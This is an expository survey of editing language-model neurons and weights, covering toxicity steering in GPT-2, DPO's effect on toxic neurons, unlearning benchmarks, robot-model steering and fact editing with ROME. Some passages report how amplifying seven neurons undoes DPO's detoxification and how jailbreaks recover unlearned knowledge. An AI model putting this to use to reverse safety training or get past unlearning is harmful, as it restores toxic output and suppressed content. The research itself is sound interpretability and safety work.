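A neuron contributes $m_i v_i$ to its layer's output. The common edits change that contribution in different ways.

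| Edit | Change in the layer's output | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the activation at $c$ | $(c-m_i)\,v_i$ | Almost every token |
| Multiply $v_i$ by $c$ | $(c-1)\,m_i v_i$ | Where the neuron is active |
| Set $v_i$ to zero | $-m_i v_i$ | Where the neuron is active |
| Add random noise $\varepsilon$ to $v_i$ | $m_i\,\varepsilon$ | Where the neuron is active |

Fixing an activation sounds like steering, but a weight edit can do the same thing. If the activation is always 3, the layer's output is

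$$\sum_{j\neq i} m_j v_j + 3v_i = \Big(\sum_j m_j v_j - m_i v_i\Big) + 3v_i$$

The part in brackets is the output with $v_i$ set to zero, and $3v_i$ is the same for every input. So deleting the value vector and adding $3v_i$ to the layer's bias, the constant vector that a GPT-2 MLP layer adds to its output, would have exactly the same effect.

After this edit, the neuron's activation no longer depends on the text. Suppose its value vector gives "thanks" a score of 0.5. The edited layer makes "thanks" $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times more likely relative to a token with a score of zero, whether the text is a letter or a list of chemical elements. On text where the activation would have been 5, the edit weakens the vector's effect.

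### Ten polite vectors in GPT-2

In 2022, Geva and colleagues used this operation to make the 24-layer GPT-2 less toxic. Their earlier results suggested that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens, so they expected promoting harmless words to make toxic ones less likely. They chose two sets of ten value vectors from the model's 98,304.

For the first set, they searched the vectors' top 30 tokens for words such as "safe" and "peace", and picked ten vectors with coherent lists. One list began with "peaceful", "stable", "healthy", "calm" and "trustworthy", and others consisted mostly of forms of "thank". The search took less than five minutes, and they did not try other combinations. For the second set, they used the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, to grade each vector's top 30 tokens as if they were a text. They then drew ten vectors at random from those that scored below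 0.1.

They fixed the activations at 3 and had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text. The percentages below show the share of continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better.

| Method | Toxic | Threatening | Profane | Perplexity |
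|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5% | 16.4% | 52.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors chosen with the scorer | 52.7% | 13.3% | 47.6% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 7.8% | 32.0% | 23.9 |
| List of banned words | 46.9% | 16.3% | 32.3% | not given |

Self-debiasing leaves the model's weights unchanged. It finds which words become more likely when the prompt includes text that encourages toxicity, then lowers the probability of those words when the model continues the original prompt.

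The automatic scorer only ruled out vectors with toxic words, so a list of units such as kg, yards and pounds would presumably have passed. The automatically selected set is therefore close to a random control, and comparing it with the hand-picked set doesn't really test human against automatic judgement. Its result suggests that forcing ten fairly arbitrary vectors to a high strength lowers toxicity by about six percentage points, whereas the hand-picked vectors lowered it by 28. What a vector promotes evidently matters, and choosing vectors that promote polite words works much better than just excluding those with toxic words.

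The hand-picked vectors also disturbed the model more. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by 14%. Some of the extra reduction in toxicity may have come from this disturbance, and a comparison at equal perplexity, with several random sets, would have shown how much. Self-debiasing achieved most of the reduction with a smaller rise in perplexity. The toxicity scores also don't measure whether a continuation makes sense, so a model that inserted thanks into every argument would score well.

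Geva and colleagues point out that their method changes how strongly information affects the model's output but doesn't alter the information itself. For example, the vectors that promote insults remain in the model.

### Toxic vectors after preference training

Ordinary safety training can leave such vectors in place too. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied the same GPT-2 model before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). This form of fine-tuning uses pairs of continuations, one preferred ($y_+$) and one rejected ($y_-$), and minimises

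$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one.

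To find the toxic vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a linear classifier applied to the model's activations, on 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then took the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. One of these promotes words like "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", another promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and several promote obscenities.

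To test the vectors, they subtracted a multiple of one direction at a time from the last layer's residual stream while the model continued 1,199 provocative prompts. After "Holy", for example, the model had continued with an obscenity, but with one value vector subtracted it wrote "Cow!"

| Model | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Minus one neuron's value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
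| Minus the first singular vector of the 128 | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| Minus the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Using one value vector achieved 60% of DPO's reduction in toxicity at the same perplexity. But this is another constant offset, applied at every token with a strength the researchers chose, so it shows that the direction can control toxicity, not that the neuron normally causes much of it. Deleting the neuron's value vector would test the neuron's normal effect more directly.

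DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors. Each set of weights, including the toxic neurons' input weights and value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The neurons became less active because small changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the directions that activate them.

Most of this shift came from neurons that were nearly inactive. GPT-2's nonlinearity gives such neurons slightly negative activations, so a change to one of their value vectors has a small effect in the opposite direction. For example, if 10,000 neurons had an activation of −0.1 and DPO moved each of their value vectors by 0.001 in the same direction, together they would move the residual stream by 1 in the opposite direction, although no single vector would have changed noticeably.

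Lee and colleagues undid the effect of DPO on toxicity by multiplying the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten. Average toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and perplexity stayed the same. In their formula, which leaves out bias terms, this scaling increases the neurons' activations but doesn't change the region of the residual stream that activates them. They describe it as enlarging that region, which would happen if the neurons had a negative bias.

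### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, tested whether DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. If it does, quietening those neurons by hand should have nearly the same effect. They used GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each model as it was before DPO, they fixed the activations of the 256 value vectors closest to a toxicity probe at their post-DPO averages. They also tried a smaller group, the neurons with at least one toxic token among their top ten.

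| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of DPO's effect, 256 closest neurons | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Number of neurons with toxic top tokens | 59 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Share of DPO's effect, those neurons | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Fixing a neuron at a constant also stops it responding to particular words, so the test removed more than DPO's average dampening does. Even so, the test had little effect in Llama and Gemma. The original explanation is therefore incomplete for GPT-2 and accounts for very little in the other two models.

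Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changes the activations of MLP neurons throughout the model. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons came to write less in the toxic direction, and the rest came to write more. Some of the first group did so by becoming more active, because their value vectors point away from toxicity. Setting every neuron in that group to its average post-DPO activation lowered toxicity more than DPO itself did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. This is less surprising given that the group excluded the neurons that DPO had moved towards toxicity.

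Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without using the trained model. They took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with or against the probe and changed their activations by 1%, in whichever direction would reduce toxicity. In Llama, toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same as with DPO, and in the other three models it fell further than with DPO. However, the output matched real Wikipedia text somewhat less well. In Llama, the F1 score for overlapping words fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO. They present this as activation editing, but if each neuron's factor is the same for all inputs, multiplying its value vector by 0.99 or 1.01 would have the same effect.

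The two studies are compatible on this point, because strongly amplifying seven neurons can be enough to make GPT-2 toxic again even if dampening toxic neurons is only a small part of how DPO made it less toxic. An edit's success in one direction is weak evidence of how the opposite edit would change the model's behaviour.

### Concept vectors in Llama and OLMo

Unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model, often targets subjects narrower than toxicity, such as Harry Potter. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConceptVectors, a benchmark for checking whether unlearning methods change the value vectors associated with a subject.

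They searched the 352,256 value vectors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B.

1. They used each vector's average score across the whole vocabulary to discard 30% of the vectors in every layer.
2. GPT-4 rated how strongly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector concentrated on one specialised topic.
3. The researchers read the lists rated above 0.85 and kept those with a clear, concrete subject, all from the middle and upper layers.
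4. They damaged each vector and kept it only if the model's answers about its subject changed much more than its answers about other subjects.

The first step, filtering by average score, is hard to justify. Only differences between scores matter, so the average is a poor guide to whether a vector singles out a subject, and the filter may have removed good candidates. The third step left 130 vectors in Llama and 245 in OLMo. One Llama vector promotes the tokens "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm", "wand" and "magic". Others concern Netflix, Amazon Alexa, UFOs and the Olympic Games. These are the vectors with clear subjects that Avrahamy and colleagues found to have unusually high kurtosis.

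For the last step, GPT-4 wrote ten simple questions about each subject, and the researchers recorded the model's answers. They then added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to every number in the value vector and asked the questions again. They compared the old and new answers using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that equals 1 when two texts are identical. A vector passed if BLEU was at least 0.2 lower on its own subject than on five other subjects.

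In all, 105 vectors passed in Llama and 180 in OLMo. Damaging them had these average effects.

| | Llama-2-7B-chat | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU on the vector's subject | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| BLEU on other subjects | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The gaps are partly a result of the selection, because the benchmark excluded vectors without a gap. The pass rates, 81% in Llama and 73% in OLMo, are better evidence that a clear word list predicts a selective effect. But the final vectors are only 0.03% of all value vectors in Llama and 0.05% in OLMo. A less strict search would find more, though probably with weaker effects.

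The noise was also large. Value vectors in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 numbers, so the noise has a length of about $0.1\sqrt{4096} = 6.4$. The damaged vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 with the originals, which implies that the noise was about five times as long as a typical original vector. The edit therefore made the neuron write a large, meaningless vector to the residual stream whenever it was active, rather than only erasing the original vector.

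The added noise could ruin an answer about Harry Potter even if the original vector had contributed nothing to it, as long as the neuron was active. Hong and colleagues report that damaging a randomly chosen concept vector left the target answers almost unchanged. This rules out a general effect of noise, but a neuron for another subject would probably have been inactive on those questions. Setting the vectors to zero would show whether the answers changed because of the added noise or because the original vector was lost. BLEU falls even when a model gives the same correct answer in different words, so a low score doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge.

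### What unlearning methods leave behind

Hong and colleagues then applied existing unlearning methods to the same subjects. Gradient difference trains the model to predict text about a subject badly while keeping its predictions on other text. DPO trains the model to prefer text about something else over its original text about the subject. NPO+KL trains only against the original text and adds a penalty for changing the model's outputs. MEMIT, a method for editing facts, changes the weights in a few chosen MLP layers. "Needle" damages the concept vector directly. The results for Llama were as follows.

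| Method | Cosine similarity of the concept vector | BLEU on the subject | BLEU on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.999 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| DPO | 0.999 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| NPO+KL | 0.999 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| MEMIT (maximum entropy) | 0.964 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Needle | 0.194 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

The first three methods changed the model's answers far more than Needle did, yet left the concept vector almost unchanged. By one measure of overlap, over 98% of its top tokens remained. The result was similar when Hong and colleagues restricted NPO+KL to the matrices that hold the value vectors. These methods also changed answers about unrelated subjects nearly as much as those about the target. Needle was much more specific but less effective, presumably because the model stores knowledge of a subject in many other places.

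The comparison favours Needle because it starts with a vector the researchers had already selected for responding well to damage. An unlearning method could also succeed without changing the value vector, by stopping the neuron from becoming active or changing what later layers do with its output.

Hong and colleagues tested whether Llama still used the vectors by measuring their activations for ten subjects. On questions about those subjects, the average activation was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. The drop after gradient difference seems too small to explain how much the answers changed, so most of that method's effect probably has another cause.

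Hong and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to produce what its training suppresses. The most effective one raised the average activation to 3.51 after gradient difference and 2.92 after DPO. They conclude that jailbreaks recover suppressed knowledge by activating its vectors. But the same attack raised the average in the original model by a similar amount, from 2.50 to 4.02, so the increase isn't specific to unlearned models. An attack in a less widely used language lowered the activations in all three models, perhaps because the model uses partly different vectors for the same subject in that language.

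Damaging the vectors made jailbreaks less effective. In Llama, with settings that kept BLEU on other subjects between 0.7 and 0.8, attacks on models edited with Needle recovered answers with a BLEU of at most 0.05. Attacks scored at least 0.4 higher on models edited with fine-tuning methods that spared other subjects equally well. Hong and colleagues chose the ten subjects because their vectors were especially specific, so this is a favourable case for editing one vector.

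### Steering robots with word vectors

Vision-language-action models, which control robots, allow a different kind of test because their output isn't text. They start from a model trained on images and text, and are then trained to produce robot movements. Many represent movements with rarely used tokens from the original vocabulary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) investigated whether vectors for words like "slow" still affect such a model's behaviour.

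They first repeated the annotation study on ten value vectors per layer in the robot model π0 and the vision-language model it came from. Recognisable patterns were about as common in both, although the robot model produces only movement tokens. Movement tokens were among the top 100 tokens for some value vectors in every layer, and were most common in the last layer.

To steer the models, they set the activations of 10 or 20 neurons with related words to a constant value, as Geva and colleagues had done in GPT-2. In simulation, they tested OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on ten tasks with ten attempts each. The robot's hand moved 28% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. The difference ranged from negligible to 149%, depending on the number of neurons and the strength of the intervention. These figures compare two interventions with each other,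 so they don't show how much either one changed the robot's normal behaviour.

Intervening on "up" vectors had much more effect in late layers than in early ones. The average movement along the measured axis was 0.098 when the intervention used vectors in all layers, 0.086 with late layers alone and 0.007 with early layers alone. This is consistent with the idea that vocabulary projection is more reliable for later layers.

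They also tested a 3-billion-parameter model, π0-FAST, on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate. The penguin demonstrations varied in height and the seal demonstrations in speed, but the instructions never mentioned either. In ten trials per condition, "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and "slow" vectors the slowest movements. Randomly chosen vectors made little difference, and adding the words to the instructions had a weaker effect than steering.

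The "high" and "fast" vectors, however, gave results similar to no intervention. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its normal path as high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered model's actions while the researchers recorded what each steered version would have done next. The test therefore measured predicted speed, not how the arm would behave if it carried out each slower step and continued from there.

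The experiments measured how the robot moved but not how well it did its job. Häon and colleagues warn that "slow and careful" vectors may be hard to separate from "slow and stuck" ones, and that a vector for "up" can have a different effect in another task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that later work has also used SAE features to steer robot models, but features from separately trained SAEs are difficult to compare across models.

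### Directions obtained from examples

All the vectors above already exist in the model, and someone then finds a name for them. Another approach starts with examples of a behaviour and calculates a direction in the space of all the weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) does this by fine-tuning the model on the unwanted behaviour and then moving the original weights the opposite way. With $\theta$ as the original weights and $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$ as the weights after fine-tuning on toxic text,

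$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta)$$

The difference in brackets is called a task vector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.52, an edit with $\lambda = 1$ would lower it to 0.48. The vector's name comes from the training examples, so nobody has to read a list of words to name it, but the edit can change every weight in the model.

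The task vector for GPT-2 Large came from fine-tuning on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. Subtracting it reduced toxic text from 4.8% to 0.8% of a thousand samples, and perplexity stayed within 0.5 of the original. A random vector had little effect on either. Training the model directly to make toxic text less likely damaged its general predictions unacceptably, and fine-tuning on non-toxic text reduced toxicity less. The increase in perplexity looks much smaller than for the ten polite vectors, but the models, prompts and scorers were different. The starting rate of toxic text was also 4.8% here and 58.5% in the earlier experiment, so the two reductions are not directly comparable.

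In a larger model, Llama-2-7B, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that subtracting an ordinary task vector could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning on toxic text makes some of the same weight changes as fine-tuning on other text, and subtracting the whole vector removes these shared changes too.

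To isolate the toxic part, the researchers compared the toxic task vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, whose training data included physics books, Roman novels and instructions. They set aside the components that the toxic vector shared with the others and subtracted only the remainder from the model's weights. This reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on the control tasks. A direction derived from labelled examples can therefore mix several functions, as a single neuron can, and they may need separating before an edit changes only the intended behaviour.

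### Topics and dispositions

Text about Harry Potter contains characteristic words, and a neuron can detect it, but a disposition such as politeness, flattery or honesty can affect text on any subject. Whether such a disposition has a single vector depends partly on the kind of vector meant.

Toxicity seems to have a useful direction in the residual stream. Yang and colleagues' probes classified over 91% of comments correctly in all four models, and subtracting the probe's direction in Llama lowered average toxicity from 0.496 to 0.335. They also cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction mediates refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests. But thousands of neurons can each write a small amount along such a direction, so its existence doesn't imply that any one value vector accounts for the behaviour. In Llama, even 256 neurons explained only 3% of what DPO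 achieved.

Toxicity may consist of several dispositions. Yang and colleagues split the toxic value vectors of GPT-2 medium into three main directions and found that many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. Different kinds of toxicity, such as hate speech and swearing, may need different edits.

Toxicity is also unusually easy to find through words, and the probes' top tokens were mostly obscenities. Yang and colleagues got broadly similar results when they replaced the probe with the average embedding of five swear words minus that of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", although in Llama the same settings left toxicity at 0.318 instead of 0.241. Flattery and dishonesty have no comparable list of words, so vocabulary projection could miss a neuron that contributed to them.

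The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 shows that a single unit can track something broad, but their network was trained only on product reviews, where sentiment matters in almost every text. In a general language model, a neuron responsible for flattery would have to activate in conversations about poems, business plans and medical symptoms alike. Fixing its activation at a constant would avoid the need to detect those conversations, but it would also apply the same change when the model was writing code or translating a contract.

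## Editing facts, and whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

A fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, is a much narrower target than politeness or flattery. A question about it also has a definite answer, so researchers can check whether an edit changed the answer, whether the model still gives the new answer when the question is reworded, and whether other facts stayed the same. The usual plan is to find where the model stores the fact and then edit the weights there. Researchers disagree about whether finding the location helps with the edit.

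### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT. They gave the model a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every MLP neuron at the blank. To do so, they raised the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value $\bar m_i$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of "Dublin":

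$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar m_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar m_i)}{\partial m_i}\,d\alpha = P(\bar m_i)-P(0)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score is the amount by which ablating the neuron would lower the answer's probability. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 with the neuron and 0.45 without it, the score is 0.15.

A neuron can score highly because of a sentence's grammar or wording, so Dai and colleagues used about nine wordings of each fact. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that recurred in most of the wordings. They started with a threshold of 70% of the wordings and adjusted it until the average fact had between two and five neurons.

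This left 4.1 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. So some of a fact's neurons seem to belong to the relation rather than to the fact.

Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for their high activations had almost no effect. The 29% drop is partly expected, because the score used to choose the neurons already measures the effect of setting them to zero. Activations on web text provide a more independent check. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on text that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on text that mentioned only the subject.

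To change a fact, Dai and colleagues edited the value vectors of its neurons. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

They also tried to erase whole relations by setting 20 value vectors to zero. For places of work, perplexity on the correct answers rose from 58 to 140, while on other relations it rose from 138 to 152. For places of birth it rose from 1,450 to 2,996, but there was little knowledge to erase, since a perplexity of 1,450 means that the model typically gave the right birthplace a probability of about 1 in 1,450 before the edit.

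### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for facts in whole layers instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its internal states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
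3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved state, at one token and one layer, and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring states just before the answer also raised the probability, as expected, but the effect at the subject's name was new.

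Meng and colleagues then restored only what particular layers had added at that token. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers recovered 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Restoring a single layer's MLP output had a negligible effect, which suggests that the model assembles the information over many layers. They hypothesised that the middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject when the model processes the end of its name, and that attention layers later copy the relevant fact to the place where the model uses it. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

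### Writing a new association into one layer

Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME) to test the hypothesis by changing weights. ROME edits the matrix $W$ that holds one layer's value vectors. They treat $W$ as a memory that turns keys into values. A key $k$ is the list of all the layer's activations at the last token of the subject (not the reading vector $k_i$ of one neuron), and the layer adds the resulting value, $Wk$, to the residual stream.

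They obtain the key $k$ by averaging the activations over 50 short random openings, each followed by the subject's name. They use gradient descent to find the value $v$, an output that would make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". They then need a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v$ for $k$ and changes the older associations as little as possible.

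Let the columns of $K$ be the old keys and those of $V$ their values. ROME minimises $\|W'K-V\|^2$ subject to $W'k=v$. It assumes that the original $W$ was already the best fit to the old associations, so that $WC = VK^\top$, where $C=KK^\top$. With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, the solution satisfies $W'C = VK^\top+\Lambda k^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(W'-W)\,C=\Lambda k^\top$, and therefore

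$$W' = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \Lambda=\frac{v-Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The denominator of $\Lambda$ is what makes the edit exact:

$$W'k = Wk+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top k = Wk+(v-Wk)=v$$

For any other key $k_j$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k^\top C^{-1}k_j)$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of $k$ that are large or frequent among the old keys, so the edit relies mainly on what is unusual about this subject. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

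Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its two outputs are scores for "Seattle" and "Paris". The old keys are $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Space Needle's key is $(1,1)$, and every key currently promotes Seattle:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad Wk=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad v=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $C^{-1}k=(\tfrac19,1)$, its product with $k$ is $\tfrac{10}{9}$, and $\Lambda=(-1.8,\,1.8)$. The new matrix is

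$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.2&-1.8\\0.2&1.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.8\\0.2&1.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The last column below gives the result of the same edit with $C$ replaced by the identity matrix, which ignores the old keys.

| Key | Output before | Output after ROME | Output if $C$ is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
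| (3, 0), old | (3, 0) | (2.4, 0.6) | (0, 3) |
| (0, 1), old | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 1.8) | (0, 1) |

Both edits succeed, but with ROME the first old key still promotes Seattle, and the total squared change over the two old keys is 7.2 instead of 20. ROME does this by changing the output for the second old key, which now promotes Paris. Using $C$ limits the total change across the old associations, so individual ones can still be lost, and those with small or rare keys are the least protected. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so most keys overlap much less than in this example.

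Later methods keep this framework. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts many facts at once. It minimises their total error instead of matching each one exactly, and spreads the change over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts the change to directions that leave the outputs for a set of preserved keys unchanged.

### Results on false facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The old answer should remain more probable for similar subjects, such as another physicist. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 edits, each made separately.

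| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. The knowledge-neuron edit hardly worked, but Dai and colleagues had designed it for BERT. Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from the limited fine-tuning. They more often found ROME's text consistent with the new fact, but also found it somewhat less fluent.

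Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and edits there generalised best at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effects. They took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Whether tracing predicts the best layer

That agreement concerns averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether it holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly, and edited each one at nine different layers. For many facts, the tracing effect was strongest outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

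Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between the size of a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of edits at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. If facts were easiest to change where they are stored, it should have been positive. They then compared how much of the variation in edit success could be predicted from the choice of layer alone and from the layer and tracing effect together.

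| Task | Method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Erase a fact | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Strengthen a fact | MEMIT | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| Restore a fact despite noise in the subject | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The last row shows the best result for tracing among 20 combinations of task and method. Hase and colleagues designed that task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, yet tracing added only 3.2 percentage points.

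The first row is weaker evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit than it looks. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation must come from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. But success on reworded prompts varied much more from fact to fact, and tracing still added only 2.4 points for ROME there. The result was also much the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

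Causal tracing may also be too unstable to identify a single layer for each fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. If the measurement is this noisy, the correlation could be near zero even if there is a real link between storage and editing. A single trace would still be an unreliable way to choose which layer to edit.

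*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing effects with edit success across layers in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA but 0.33 for Dream, where edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effects had declined. These correlations compare layers rather than individual facts, so the result for LLaDA resembles the agreement Meng and colleagues found and doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

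### Facts or patterns of wording

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, doubt that these methods find knowledge at all. They applied the scoring method of Dai and colleagues to grammar, using sentences that made BERT choose between words such as "that" and "those" before a noun. The method found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. It identified the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those".

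Suppressing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those". By the standards of this field, that is good evidence for the name "plural". But the probability of "scattered" fell too, and that word occurs more often with plurals but can also describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not the rule of grammar.

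The edits were also weak. Suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

ROME changed the edited statements almost every time, but the changes often didn't carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but its continuation of a sentence beginning with "Rome" still described the city as the capital of Italy. After another edit, its output recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

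Both failures are unsurprising given ROME's formula. The edit responds to a key computed from one subject's name, and "Rome" or "tooth pain" produces a different key. Meng and colleagues had already said that reversing a fact requires a second edit. A model that stores the two directions separately would fail the reversal test even if ROME had changed the right weights for one of them. The synonym failure is harder to reconcile with the idea that ROME edits a concept, because it suggests that the edit attaches to particular words, at least in this example.

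Some of the disagreement is over whether such associations count as "knowledge", which no experiment will settle. Unlike Hase and colleagues, Niu and colleagues expect a fuller account of the model's computations, including attention, to lead to better edits.

### Successful edits in random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested more directly whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used probes to find 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and had made the model's answers more truthful by adding fixed vectors to those heads' outputs. The same edit at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, which seemed to be good evidence that the method had found the right heads.

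Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with trained ones. They used pairs of true and false answers to optimise a rank-one weight change in each layer that could write only through the chosen heads. At the 16 located heads, the edit was about as effective as training the output matrices of every attention layer. At random heads, it was often just as effective. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, each of five was enough by itself, and none of the five stood out in the probes.

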